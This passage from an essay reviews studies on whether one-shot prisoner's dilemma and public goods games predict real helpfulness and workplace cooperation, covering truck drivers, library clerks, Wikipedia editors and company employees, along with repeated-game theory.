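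If noise is the problem, combining several games and several helpful behaviours should strengthen the correlation. In the 2020 study by Haesevoets and colleagues, the Belgian students who played eight prisoner's dilemmas also played eight public goods games and eight commons dilemmas, in which players decide how much to take from a shared pool, and completed the Social Value Orientation slider. Some of the 12 measures of helpful behaviour came close to real decisions, such as an invitation to register as a blood donor, for which willing students gave their name and address. These were the average correlations:

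| Measure | With one helpful behaviour | With all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
| One prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Eight prisoner's dilemmas | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| One public goods game | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Eight public goods games | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| One commons dilemma | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Eight commons dilemmas | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Slider (six choices) | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Adding more games improved predictions of behaviour outside the laboratory more for the prisoner's dilemma than for the public goods game, as expected if an all-or-nothing choice is a noisier measure than a graded one. But researchers with time for only one game would improve their predictions just as much by recording more of what people do outside the game.

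Noise cannot explain all the results in the table. The eight commons dilemmas predicted almost nothing, even though their combined reliability was 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the prisoner's dilemmas. Haesevoets and colleagues suggest that the students cooperated too much in the commons dilemmas for the game to distinguish between them. Alternatively, the game may have reliably measured something that has little to do with helpfulness.

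The correlation of 0.28 may also overestimate how well eight prisoner's dilemmas predict actual behaviour. The students reported most of the helpful behaviours themselves, just before playing. Someone who has just told a researcher that she gives to charity and offers her seat on the bus may cooperate to stay consistent with her answers.

### Mismatched situations

Unlike someone asked for help, a player in a prisoner's dilemma never sees her partner, isn't asked for anything, and gets a result that depends on what the partner does. Someone who defects because she distrusts strangers might still happily carry a box for a stranger, since she isn't relying on the stranger to do anything in return.

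Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a game predicts helpful behaviour better when it is more like the situation outside the laboratory. They ran three experiments with different versions of the dictator game, adding features of a real donation step by step: a recipient in need, money the participant had earned, and a face-to-face encounter. A few days later, as participants crossed a university square with €15 they had just received, a woman with a collecting bucket asked them to give to a charity. Some weeks after that, they received an email with a link to information about volunteering.

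As the game became more like the request in the square, it became much better at predicting who gave, but the added features did not help it predict who followed the link about volunteering. This is good evidence that differences between the game and the outside situation weaken the usual correlations. It also means that the game predicted better by becoming less general, because it now closely resembled one kind of donation. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had pointed out earlier that if researchers made the outside situation a copy of the game, a high correlation would not show that the game predicts anything else.

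Whether a situation counts as mismatched also depends on what a game is supposed to predict, which researchers rarely say in advance. They have compared choices in games with how people fish for shrimp, drink beer and register library books. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, tried to settle the matter by finding out what experimenters expect the games to predict. They read 52 papers from leading economics journals that used dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods games, and 34 (65%) linked the games to at least one setting outside the laboratory.

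They then had ChatGPT-4o search 433 papers from six other journals, and it found such links in 88% of them. Human readers would probably have found fewer, because the model had also found links in 87% of the papers it selected from the leading journals. 89 people on a mailing list for experimental economists also rated 22 kinds of setting and suggested their own examples. In the combined ranking, social and household interactions came first and charity second.

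These expectations make the London results harder to dismiss. Economists most expect the dictator game to predict charitable behaviour, which made up nearly half (48%) of the examples they gave for it. But gifts in the game were not significantly correlated with gifts to either the children's charity (−0.25) or the environmental one (0.20).

The same ranking counts less against the public goods game. Experts linked that game most strongly to groups and teams, and charity came only sixth, so requests for donations were a less direct test of it. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla left out the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody else has asked experts about it. Their answers would probably be similar, since it is so close to a public goods game.

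### Is there a general disposition to find?

Perhaps the games predict little because people are not generally helpful or unhelpful. Wang and Navarro-Martinez connect their results to an old debate in psychology, in which researchers showed that people's behaviour usually varies much more between situations than the idea of a fixed character suggests. Mullett and colleagues add that if someone's type in one game doesn't predict how she plays other games, it is unlikely to predict what she does outside the laboratory. Choices in different kinds of game do correlate, but often at only about 0.2.

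The 12 helpful behaviours in the Belgian data had a combined reliability of 0.81, which implies an average correlation of about 0.26 between any two of them. Knowing that a student gave money to good causes was therefore only a modest guide to whether she would volunteer. By this rough benchmark, a single prisoner's dilemma, at 0.11, predicted less than half as well as another helpful behaviour, but no measure of one act could have predicted very well.

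Still, the correlation of 0.26 is positive, as are those of 0.28 for eight prisoner's dilemmas and 0.35 for the slider. Combining behaviours as different as giving blood and taking the train raised these correlations, which should not have happened if people had no general tendency to help. Some of the agreement may come from students who like to describe themselves as virtuous in every answer, but the slider and the games asked for choices about money, not self-descriptions. Most plausibly, people have a weak general disposition to help, and noise and mismatched situations hide much of it.

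Each participant in the London study received only one request, so the study cannot show whether the people who gave to charity would also have lent their phones. A better study would make several different requests of the same few hundred people over some months, and have them play several prisoner's dilemmas on separate days. If people's responses to the different requests were unrelated, no game could predict them all. If the responses were closely related and the games still failed to predict them, the problem would be with the games.

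## Does it predict cooperation at work?

The game has a better chance of predicting how people behave in shared work than how they respond to a request in the street. Colleagues gain from each other's effort, much as players gain from each other's cooperation, and an employer's records can cover months instead of a few minutes. Records are also more convincing than self-descriptions, since what students in Verona said about teamwork did not predict how they played for real money. Several groups of researchers have therefore given an economic game to workers, volunteers or students and compared their choices with what they did on the job. Most used a public goods game, but one large study used the prisoner's dilemma itself.

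### Truck drivers and faulty trailers

In *Lab Measures of Other-Regarding Preferences Can Predict Some Related On-the-Job Behavior*, Burks, Nosenzo and colleagues (2016) studied trainees at the driving school of a large trucking company in the American Midwest. Of the trainees approached, 91% agreed to take part. They played a sequential prisoner's dilemma once, for real money, with an anonymous partner in the same room. Each player started with $5. The first mover could send all of it or nothing, the second mover could send any whole number of dollars, and the researchers doubled whatever either player sent. If both sent everything, each got $10, and if both sent nothing, each kept $5. If the first mover sent $5 and the second sent nothing, the second ended up with $15 and the first with nothing.

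Each trainee chose as both first and second mover before a random draw assigned the roles. For the second move, they gave a response to each possible first move (the strategy method). The researchers sorted the trainees into types by their responses to receiving nothing and to receiving the full amount. About 65% fitted a type exactly, and the researchers assigned most of the others to the nearest type. Of the 645 trainee drivers with complete records, 24% were free riders, 47% were conditional cooperators and 27% cooperated whatever the first mover did. The researchers left out the other 12, who fitted no type.

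The company owned about three times as many trailers as tractors, so drivers constantly switched trailers. They were supposed to report any flat tyre or broken light they noticed by satellite message. But the satellite unit worked only when the truck was stationary, and the company paid drivers mostly by the mile. A driver who had finished with a trailer could save time by not reporting a fault, which would then delay the next driver to use the trailer.

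Nobody could identify a driver who did this, because customers' staff also moved the trailers and a tyre with a slow leak might have looked fine when the last driver left it. Managers knew this and did not try to enforce the rule. Drivers worked alone and seldom met each other, so someone who reported a fault could not expect the next driver to return the favour. Reporting a fault was therefore much like cooperating with a stranger in a one-shot game. This anonymity makes the study a good test of the game, but few jobs are so anonymous, so the study is a poor guide to offices where people work together every day.

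The company recorded messages from June 2006 to October 2008. The researchers could follow each driver for 56 weeks on average, and some for about two years:

| Type in the game | Trailer reports per 100 work assignments | Researchers' weekly surveys answered |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 0.92 | 36% |
| Conditional cooperators | 1.62 | 39% |
| Cooperated whatever the partner did | 1.69 | 40% |

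Free riders sent significantly fewer trailer reports than either of the other types (p = 0.004 and p = 0.025), which did not differ from each other. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education, home terminal, type of work and other characteristics. In a statistical model for counts with those adjustments, the estimated reporting rate was about 55% higher for conditional cooperators than for free riders, and about 40% higher for those who always cooperated. Burks and colleagues give a figure of about 20% in their main text, but they divided an estimate for one week by the number of reports a driver sent in the whole period.

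These differences between averages look larger than the link across individual drivers. Half of the drivers never sent a report, and the median driver sent one. The published test statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.13 between a driver's reporting rate and being a conditional cooperator instead of a free rider. That is close to 0.14, the average correlation between games and helpful behaviour in earlier studies. The correlation is probably weak partly because the researchers could not separate reports that only helped somebody else from those that also helped the sender. Even a selfish driver will report a trailer that is unsafe for the current job, because she needs a replacement.

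### Why the game did not predict survey answers

Every week the company also sent drivers two questions for the researchers, about job satisfaction and the miles they expected to drive. Answering took about as much effort as reporting a trailer, used the same satellite unit and earned the driver nothing. The 619 drivers in this part of the study answered 38% of the surveys on average. Free riders answered slightly fewer than the others, but the differences were not statistically significant and shrank when the researchers adjusted for drivers' characteristics.

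Burks and colleagues suggest that the difference is who benefits. A trailer report helps a fellow driver, and the partner in the game was a fellow trainee, but the survey helped academics. Drivers may not feel that the norms they follow among themselves apply to outsiders. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the study to test this idea and cannot rule out other explanations.

An alternative explanation is that the survey was not a dilemma. If all drivers report faults, they all get better trailers, but a driver gains nothing when a colleague answers a survey. Answering is a one-way favour, closer to giving money in a dictator game. The researchers could also see who answered, and had told trainees about the surveys when the trainees joined the study, so some free riders may have felt obliged to reply.

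The contrast may also be smaller than it appears. For the same comparison between conditional cooperators and free riders, the test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.05 with answering surveys. The gap between 0.13 and 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.07 if the two results are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the game predicts trailer reports, but it does not show that the game predicts them better than it predicts whether people answer surveys.

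### Changing the incentives in a library

A stronger way to find out whether incentives matter is to give people the same job under different rules. Englmaier and Gebhardt (2011), in *Free-Riding in the Lab and in the Field*, did this at the University of Munich. They hired 103 people to enter library books into a database for €55 each. The clerks worked in shifts of four, in separate offices, and did not know that they were in an experiment. Each shift worked under one of three rules:

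- All four clerks could leave when the group had entered 680 books.
- Each clerk could leave after entering 170 books.
- Everyone had to stay for three and a half hours, however many books they entered.

Only the first rule allows free riding. A clerk who works slowly under that rule leaves more books for the other three, who then have to stay longer. Under the second rule a slow clerk delays only herself, and under the third her speed doesn't affect when anyone leaves.

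About two weeks after the work, 49 of the clerks came to a laboratory and played a public goods game in groups of four. It was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a one-shot game, since the same four people played ten rounds together, and everyone did this twice with different groups. Englmaier and Gebhardt then compared each clerk's average contribution with how fast she had entered books, adjusted for her score on a typing test:

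| When clerks could leave | Clerks who also played the game | Correlation between contribution and speed |
|---|---|---|
| After the group's 680 books | 20 | 0.57 |
| After their own 170 books | 16 | 0.44 |
| After three and a half hours | 13 | −0.09 |

Under the group rule, clerks who contributed one standard deviation more in the game worked about 11% faster. That difference is nearly as large as the 13% associated with a typing score one standard deviation higher.

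The second and third rules served as placebo conditions. Without them, the correlation of 0.57 might only mean that people who contribute more in a game are more diligent, or keener to please whoever is paying them, and so work faster under any rule. When Englmaier and Gebhardt combined the two placebo conditions, the correlation was only 0.04, which suggests that general diligence was not responsible.

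The separate results are less clear. With so few people, 0.44 can't be statistically distinguished from 0.57, although it was not quite significant by itself (p = 0.09). Only the fixed-time rule produced a correlation near zero, and that result is based on 13 clerks. The first two rules both let people go home early if they worked fast, so perhaps contributors respond more strongly to a target, whether or not they share it with others. Englmaier and Gebhardt guess instead that cooperative people are less competitive and so lose less motivation when faster colleagues leave before them. A new experiment would need about 170 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 under a group rule from zero under an individual one.

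What clerks contributed in the first round predicted their speed under the group rule (a correlation of 0.54), but the correlation for the last round was lower and not significant (0.33). In the last round, as in a one-shot game, nobody can encourage others to contribute later. Some of the people who worked hard in the library may therefore have been good at sustaining profitable cooperation, a skill that is useful at work but that a one-shot game is meant to exclude.

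### Volunteers who build something together

Wikipedia is a public good in the economist's sense, because writing an article takes an editor time and everyone can read it for free. For *Public Good Superstars*, Hergueux, Algan and colleagues (2024) recruited 730 editors through a banner on the site in December 2011 and had them play a one-shot public goods game. Editors played in groups of four with $10 each, and every dollar contributed paid 40 cents to each member. They also stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. The researchers then tracked their editing until November 2020.

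Among casual editors, those who matched other people's contributions more closely in the game went on to write more for Wikipedia, and the link lasted for most of the nine years. Editors who had received awards from other editors, whom the researchers call superstars, were more cooperative on average than casual editors, but their choices in the game did not predict which of them wrote the most.

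A wish for recognition was a better predictor of heavy contribution to Wikipedia. The researchers measured it by having people rate how much editors' personal pages seemed designed to impress, and by checking whether superstars displayed their awards prominently. Even among casual editors, it predicted how much they wrote far better than reciprocity in the game did. Hergueux and colleagues point out that someone who tries to match others has no reason to do far more than everybody else. A game that mainly separates free riders from conditional cooperators may therefore identify people who will do their share, but it is poorly suited to finding the few who do most of the work on a project.

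The outcome researchers choose also matters. Editors who wrote more tended to write lower-quality material, as judged by other editors. Those who wanted recognition followed this pattern, and Hergueux and colleagues think they concentrated on quantity because it is easier for others to see. Researchers would rate these editors as exceptionally cooperative if they counted edits, but might not if they judged the text.

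Developers of free, open-source software face a similar dilemma. *Social Exchange and the Reciprocity Roller Coaster* (2020) reports results from the same one-shot public goods game, played by 1,194 developers on Sourceforge, a website that hosts open-source projects. Projects whose members fully matched others' contributions in the game scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on a measure of success than projects whose members did not respond to others at all. The measure combined the number of users with how much the team programmed and communicated. The link was statistically significant, but reciprocity in the game explained less than 1% of the differences in success between projects. In almost nine out of ten projects, only one member had played, so the game gave a very rough picture of the team.

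The researchers had recruited people from projects that were still active, so their sample left out teams that had already fallen apart. To include those teams, they built a second measure from old work records, based on how much more each developer did after a month in which teammates had been busy. On this measure, teams made up entirely of strong reciprocators were about 12 percentage points more likely to fall apart than teams with none, although they did better if they survived. A likely reason is that reciprocators do less after their teammates have a quiet month, so a temporary lull can end a project.

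Developers' choices in the game explained only about 1% of the variation in the second measure, so this result does not show that the game predicts failure. But it does expose a weakness in research that links games to work. Researchers usually recruit from teams that still exist, and if cooperative teams do unusually well or badly early on, the surviving teams are an unrepresentative sample. The trucking study had a similar problem, because about 300 of the 958 drivers who finished training left before the company began recording messages.

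Algan, Benkler and colleagues had about 1,200 open-source developers play trust, dictator and public goods games. They found that the more socially motivated developers took part in fewer projects but cooperated more intensively. These developers would therefore look less cooperative than the rest by number of projects but more cooperative by effort within a project.

### Jobs that reward individual results

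Most employees know who they work with and are not volunteers, and many earn more by meeting their own targets than by helping colleagues meet theirs. For *Cooperation in a Company* (2020), Deversi, Kocher and Schwieren invited 2,799 employees of a large software company to play a one-shot public goods game online, and 910 did. They played in anonymous groups of three. Each player had €10, and every euro contributed paid 50 cents to each member of the group.

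The researchers classified employees by what they would contribute at each possible level of contribution by the other two. Averaged over all the levels, 201 people gave less than the others ("net-takers"), 364 gave the same ("matchers") and 345 gave more ("net-givers").

They compared the groups on the company's system for thanking colleagues, in which employees send awards to public-spirited co-workers with a written justification of at least 150 characters. After adjusting for job, seniority and other characteristics, net-givers sent more than twice as many awards as net-takers and received 51% more. Matchers, who are mostly conditional cooperators, sent and received no more than net-takers. The figures for sending are imprecise because only about 11% of employees sent any awards. Writing a few sentences of thanks is also a minor form of cooperation. Awards received are better evidence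 of cooperation because they reflect colleagues' opinions, though employees could also give them for other things, such as keeping promises.

Cooperative employees did worse financially. Net-givers' annual pay rises were 1.5 percentage points lower than net-takers', and their yearly share awards were lower by about 1% of salary. Both gaps came from the roughly one in five participants whose bonuses depended on individual performance, among whom net-givers' pay rises were 4.4 points lower. Employees whose bonuses depended on the whole company's performance showed no such difference.

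Perhaps net-givers with individual targets spent time helping colleagues that they could have spent on their own results. The company's records cannot confirm this because they do not include how much anyone helped. Net-takers may also have been better at selling or at asking for more money. Deversi and colleagues doubt that skill explains the gap, because net-takers received larger rises even in the part of the business that depended most on teamwork. Pay could also influence how employees play the game. Employees with individual bonuses were more likely to be net-takers, but those who had been at the company longer were no more selfish than newcomers. This suggests that less cooperative people choose such jobs more often, and gives little sign that the jobs make people selfish.

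Individual rewards had a similar effect among students. In *Teamwork revisited*, von Bieberstein, Gehrlein and Güntner (2020) studied first-year mathematics students at a German university who did their weekly homework in pairs. Most students could not solve the problems alone. But each pair needed only half the points to qualify for the exam, and each student's result then depended on their own exam.

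In the twelfth week of term, the students played a two-person, one-shot public goods game. Each had €5, and every euro contributed paid 70 cents to each player. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which players can cooperate partially. Each student was paired with someone at another university, so they couldn't use the game to reward or punish their homework partners. The main analysis covered 111 students, including 54 conditional cooperators and 19 free riders.

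Conditional cooperators did not do significantly better in the exam than students who fitted no clear type, and neither did their homework partners. Free riders scored 7 to 10 points higher out of 60, after adjusting for their marks in a mathematics test at the start of term, and their partners rated them as more competent. Having a free rider as a partner did not seem to lower a student's score, but the estimated effect of 0.4 points had a standard error of 5.0, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 10.

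Free riders may have spent less time preparing for the joint sessions, although the evidence for that is weak. If they did, the game predicted free riding at work reasonably well, and the null result for exam scores was because exams do not measure cooperation. Von Bieberstein and colleagues suggest that firms might even benefit from hiring selfish people for jobs of this kind, but 19 free riders in one mathematics course are weak support for that. The students had also worked with their partners for months before they played, so good or bad experiences with them could have affected their choices in the game.

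Essl, von Bieberstein and colleagues (2023) studied salespeople in an Austrian retail chain using an incentivised game, which Deversi and colleagues describe as a modified trust game. Salespeople who took others' welfare into account earned more revenue from each customer but made fewer sales per day. The two effects cancelled out, leaving no significant association with total revenue, so measuring only total revenue would have hidden both. Elsewhere, cooperative workers seem to earn more. Deversi and colleagues cite a study by Abigail Barr and Pieter Serneels in which factory workers in Ghana who were more trustworthy in a game had higher wages.

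### When the incentives match

The game has predicted work behaviour best when workers give something up and colleagues share the benefit, as in reporting a trailer, entering books towards a group target, or editing Wikipedia in one's spare time. In the mathematics course, and for the minority of software employees with individual bonuses, rewards depended largely on a person's own results, and cooperative players did no better than others or did worse. An employer can therefore expect to learn something from the game about who will free ride when free riding is possible, but very little about who will perform well.

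This pattern is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than the number of studies suggests. Only Englmaier and Gebhardt changed the incentives while keeping the job the same, and they studied 49 people. The other jobs differ in many ways besides their incentives, and researchers can easily decide after seeing the results that a task did or didn't resemble the game. For example, answering the truck drivers' survey looks like cooperation that takes effort, but a researcher who knew that the game had failed to predict it could decide that it didn't resemble the game.

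Even when a game's incentives match those of the real setting, it may not predict how much people cooperate there. The game predicted how much Wikipedia's casual editors wrote but not how much its superstars wrote, although both groups contribute to the same encyclopedia under the same rules. A public goods game also failed to predict contributions to the village fund in Sierra Leone, although its incentives closely matched the fund's.

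Even a real link may be too weak to help with hiring. If the trucking company had rejected every free rider, it would have turned away a quarter of its recruits, and the average rate of trailer reports among drivers in the study would have risen by 12%, from about 1.47 to about 1.65 per 100 assignments. The gain would probably have been smaller in practice, because applicants who knew that a job depended on the game would have had a selfish reason to cooperate.

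## What does collaborative work involve that the game leaves out?

Suppose two colleagues, Ruth and Daniel, have a month to write a report together. Each would rather leave the dull parts to the other, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. But they will exchange drafts many times, they can talk, and the report may turn out badly even if neither is selfish. They may also have chosen each other, and they have a manager. The one-shot game has none of these features, and most of them make a single anonymous choice a worse predictor of what Ruth or Daniel will do.

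### Working together for a month

If Daniel leaves the dull work to Ruth this week, she can do the same to him next week. This threat can make cooperation pay even for a selfish person. Suppose they repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and after every round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Ruth cooperates until Daniel defects once and then defects for good, a strategy known as grim trigger. If Daniel always cooperates, he can expect to earn

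R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If he defects now, he gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating earns at least as much when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the $5 game at Santa Barbara, where T = $7, R = $5 and P = $2, the threshold is 2/5, or 0.4. A game with that chance of continuing after each round lasts fewer than two rounds on average, so a selfish player can have reason to cooperate with such a partner even when the game is likely to be short. Charness and colleagues also ran versions with R at $3, $4 and $6, for which the thresholds are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

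Colleagues who exchange work every weekday for a month play about twenty rounds, the average length of a game with a δ of 0.95. However, Ruth and Daniel know when the month ends. Selfish players who know which round is the last will defect in it, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. Charness and colleagues describe a solution that David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson found in 1982. If there is even a small chance that one of the players is committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, both players will cooperate until the last few rounds. And if Ruth and Daniel expect to work together again, the end of the month is not the last round.

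A selfish person therefore has good reason to cooperate with a colleague, even if he would defect on a stranger he will never meet again. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* (Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi, 2025) examines how much this weakens the one-shot game as a predictor. In the study, 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn played a prisoner's dilemma both as a one-shot game and as a repeated one.

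The students first played a sequential version once, with T = €25, R = €15, P = €10 and S = 0. The researchers classed the 44% who would return a first mover's cooperation as prosocial and the rest as selfish. In most sessions, the researchers then formed groups of about ten that were all prosocial, all selfish or mixed. Each student played the same game repeatedly with one member of the group until a random draw ended the match, then started a new match with another member. Most of the experiments had twenty of these matches.

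With these payoffs the threshold for δ is 10/15, or 0.67. Kölle and colleagues set δ at 0.6 in some experiments, so that selfish players had no reason to cooperate with each other, and at 0.8 in another. These are the percentages who cooperated in the first round with each partner:

| Experiment | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6, students knew the type of group | 72% | 35% | 18% |
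| δ = 0.6, students did not know | 68% | 46% | 22% |
| δ = 0.8, students knew | 85% | 67% | 40% |

Raising δ increased cooperation most in the mixed and selfish groups. But selfish groups with a high δ still cooperated much less than prosocial groups with a low δ, so the students' one-shot responses still helped predict cooperation when the game was repeated.

Part of the gap between prosocial and selfish groups comes from experience, because a student surrounded by cooperators has more reason to keep cooperating. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Preferences under the Shadow of the Future* (Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi, 2023), reports first-round choices, which students made before they had any experience of their partners. In the experiment where students did not know how the researchers had formed the groups, 64% of those in prosocial groups cooperated in the first round, compared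 with 26% in selfish groups. This difference reflects the individuals. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, far stronger than the 0.13 between truck drivers' choices in a game and their trailer reports. But the students made both choices in one session with the same payoffs, while the drivers' reports covered many months of a different activity.

The prediction also relied on how students responded to cooperation. As first movers, 40% of the prosocial students defected and 19% of the selfish ones cooperated. Sorting students by that choice instead would have classified 28% of them differently.

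Kölle and colleagues suggested in the earlier version that organisations could benefit from grouping people with similar social preferences. In their main experiment, cooperation averaged 45% across one prosocial and one selfish group, compared with 35% in mixed groups. Separate groups had no such advantage in the other two experiments in the table. The averages were 45% for separate groups and 46% for mixed ones when students did not know the type of group, and about 63% and 67% when δ was 0.8. Separating people clearly helped the prosocial students, but it did not reliably raise cooperation overall.

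### Talking before and during the work

Players in the standard one-shot game can't communicate with each other. In 1995 David Sally reviewed 35 years of experiments and found that communication raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points. Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 results and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise in the cooperation rate from 50% to about 86%. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. Balliet also found that communication helped more in larger groups, and that it made no significant difference whether people talked before a repeated dilemma or during it.

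The meta-analysis *Institutions and Cooperation* found a much smaller rise, of about 13 points. It compared separate studies that also differed in other ways, so it may understate the effect of talking.

Promises seem to be an important reason talking increases cooperation. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students meet in groups of three and then choose privately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. The researchers added a random amount to each student's total payment so that nobody could tell who had defected. Some groups could talk for up to ten minutes and others for up to thirty, but neither could make promises about the game. Defection was about 9 percentage points lower after the longer conversations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third version that allowed promises, defection was 33 points lower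 than after the short conversations.

The researchers recorded several conversations from the third version, and everyone in them promised to cooperate. Players in that version still defected about a quarter of the time. Promises therefore did little to distinguish cooperators from defectors, although making one probably led some people to cooperate.

Promises also nearly removed the difference between economics students and others. Without promises, economics students defected in 72% of their choices and other students in 47%. With promises, the figures were 29% and 26%. Predictions based only on the choices made without promises would therefore have greatly overstated the difference between the groups when they could make promises. If individual differences shrink in the same way, the anonymous choice is less informative about colleagues who can talk to each other, like Ruth and Daniel.

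People who have met their partners can also treat one differently from another. Of the 267 students, 60 cooperated with one partner and defected against the other, even though the payoffs were the same. An anonymous choice can't show whether Daniel would cooperate with Ruth in particular.

*The Sources of the Communication Gap*, an experiment on why talking increases cooperation, distinguishes three possible explanations. Conversation may lead people to make promises, make them feel closer, or help them judge who is likely to cooperate. The paper reports that promises were important but did not account for the largest part of the increase.

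In another experiment published in 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan had 99 people talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, and then predict what the other two would do. The predictions were more accurate than chance. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined this result with five similar experiments, three of them their own. They left out people who had openly said they would defect, because their choices were easy to predict.

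Across the six experiments, the odds that someone predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the other person cooperated as when that person defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If half of people cooperate and half of predictions are for cooperation, this means about 60% of predictions are correct, compared with 50% by chance. The results varied a lot, and one of the experiments by Sparks and colleagues found no sign of accurate prediction.

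Ordinary small talk may reveal less about whether someone will cooperate. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 American students chat in groups of three for ten minutes without knowing that they would play a game. Their predictions of who would defect were no better than chance. The length of the conversation does not fully explain this, because two of the successful experiments also allowed only ten minutes. People who know about the game may ask more useful questions and pay closer attention to the answers.

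Ruth and Daniel know that they will depend on each other, so their conversations are closer to those in the announced games. If people can predict slightly better than chance after half an hour, Ruth should learn far more about Daniel from a few weeks of exchanging drafts. By then she may learn little more from how he once treated a stranger.

### When nobody is tempted to defect

The report could fail even if Ruth and Daniel would both rather produce a thorough report than let the other do all the work. Suppose the payoff for defecting on a cooperator in the Santa Barbara game falls from $7 to $4, while the other payoffs stay the same:

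| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | $5 each | player $1, partner $4 |
| **Player defects** | player $4, partner $1 | $2 each |

A player whose partner cooperates now earns most by cooperating too, so the game is a stag hunt and no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag by himself gets little or nothing.

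The game has two equilibria, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. A selfish player who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *q* expects 1 + 4*q* dollars from cooperating and 2 + 2*q* from defecting, so she should cooperate when *q* is at least one half. Two players who each think the chance is 40% will both defect and earn $2 each, although both would have preferred the $5 each from cooperating and neither wanted to exploit the other.

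Something similar happens when Ruth plans a detailed analysis that is worth doing only if Daniel collects good data, and Daniel thinks the data are worth collecting only if Ruth does the analysis. Each doubts that the other will find the time, so they settle for a superficial report. They lacked only an agreement about who would do what, but a manager seeing the report might conclude that they were lazy.

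Talking should help more here than in a prisoner's dilemma. If Daniel promises to collect the data and Ruth believes him, he has a selfish reason to keep his promise, because he would rather have the thorough report.

Goodwill and a long future can both turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. As Kölle and colleagues point out, two people who each want to return cooperation will both cooperate if they expect it of each other and both defect if they don't. Repetition has a similar effect on selfish players. In the experiment with δ = 0.8, the threshold of 0.67 assumes that the partner is sure to play grim trigger, but the partner might always defect instead. Starting with cooperation gains a player €10 if her partner plays grim trigger and loses her €10 if her partner always defects, so a selfish player should cooperate only if she thinks grim trigger is at least 50% likely.

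Someone who defects in the one-shot game out of greed can still be a reliable colleague when both people gain from doing the work well. The game may be more informative about someone who defected because she expected the worst of strangers, since she may also hesitate to start the thorough version of a report. But her expectations of a colleague will depend more on how he has behaved before.

### Skill and unclear results

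A player in the laboratory can tell from the payoffs what her partner did. Ruth sees only Daniel's draft, whose quality depends on his effort, his ability and the difficulty of his part. Suppose he produces a good draft 80% of the time when he works hard and 40% when he doesn't, and Ruth starts out 70% sure that he is working hard. After one poor draft, she should be only 44% sure. If she then stops making an effort herself, she may be punishing a hard-working colleague for bad luck.

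Grim trigger works badly in these conditions. Even if Daniel works hard every time, there is a 67% chance that at least one of his first five drafts will be poor. Ruth has to be patient enough to overlook an occasional bad draft, but not so patient that Daniel can stop trying. The one-shot game doesn't test this kind of judgement.

It can also be hard to tell which action is the cooperative one. If Ruth rewrites Daniel's section, she may be saving him work or making him feel that his work was wasted. If she approves everything he sends, she may be pleasant to work with but leave mistakes in the report. When Daniel delivers nothing, Ruth has to find out whether he is leaving the work to her, waiting for her to go first, or unable to do the statistics, because she would need to respond differently in each case.

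Experiments on repeated games show that keeping cooperation going takes ability as well as goodwill. In 2019 Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped people by their scores on an intelligence test and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Only the high-scoring groups came to cooperate consistently, according to *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026), which also reports a similar experiment.

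Strong temptation probably does not explain such failures. In the 2026 experiment, the payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, so a player gained only 2 units by defecting on a cooperator. The threshold for δ is 2/25, or 0.08, so someone whose partner plays grim trigger should cooperate unless the game is almost certain to end after the current round.

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A player may know what her strategy requires and still do something else, or she may respond wrongly to what her partner has done. To study the first kind, they had people make 25 choices about dividing points between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. They scored how consistent each person's choices were, sorted people into four groups by score, and had them play the repeated game within their group. The more consistent people cooperated more, mainly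 because they made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies. People with higher intelligence scores also cooperated more, but mainly because they responded better to their partners.

One mistake can lower both players' earnings for many rounds. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both play tit-for-tat in the $5 game, and Daniel defects once by accident. Ruth defects in the next round, just as he returns to cooperating. He then copies her defection while she copies his cooperation, and they take turns defecting until one of them breaks the pattern. Their average earnings fall from $5 a round to $4. The same thing could happen between colleagues after one of them forgets a deadline.

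Researchers can learn little about these abilities from one-shot choices. In the experiments by Kölle and colleagues, prosocial students solved an average of 4.43 out of ten reasoning puzzles, and selfish students solved 4.49. At Santa Barbara, students with higher exam scores cooperated only slightly more. A researcher could therefore identify everyone who wants to cooperate without knowing which of them can keep cooperating for a month.

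### Choosing a partner

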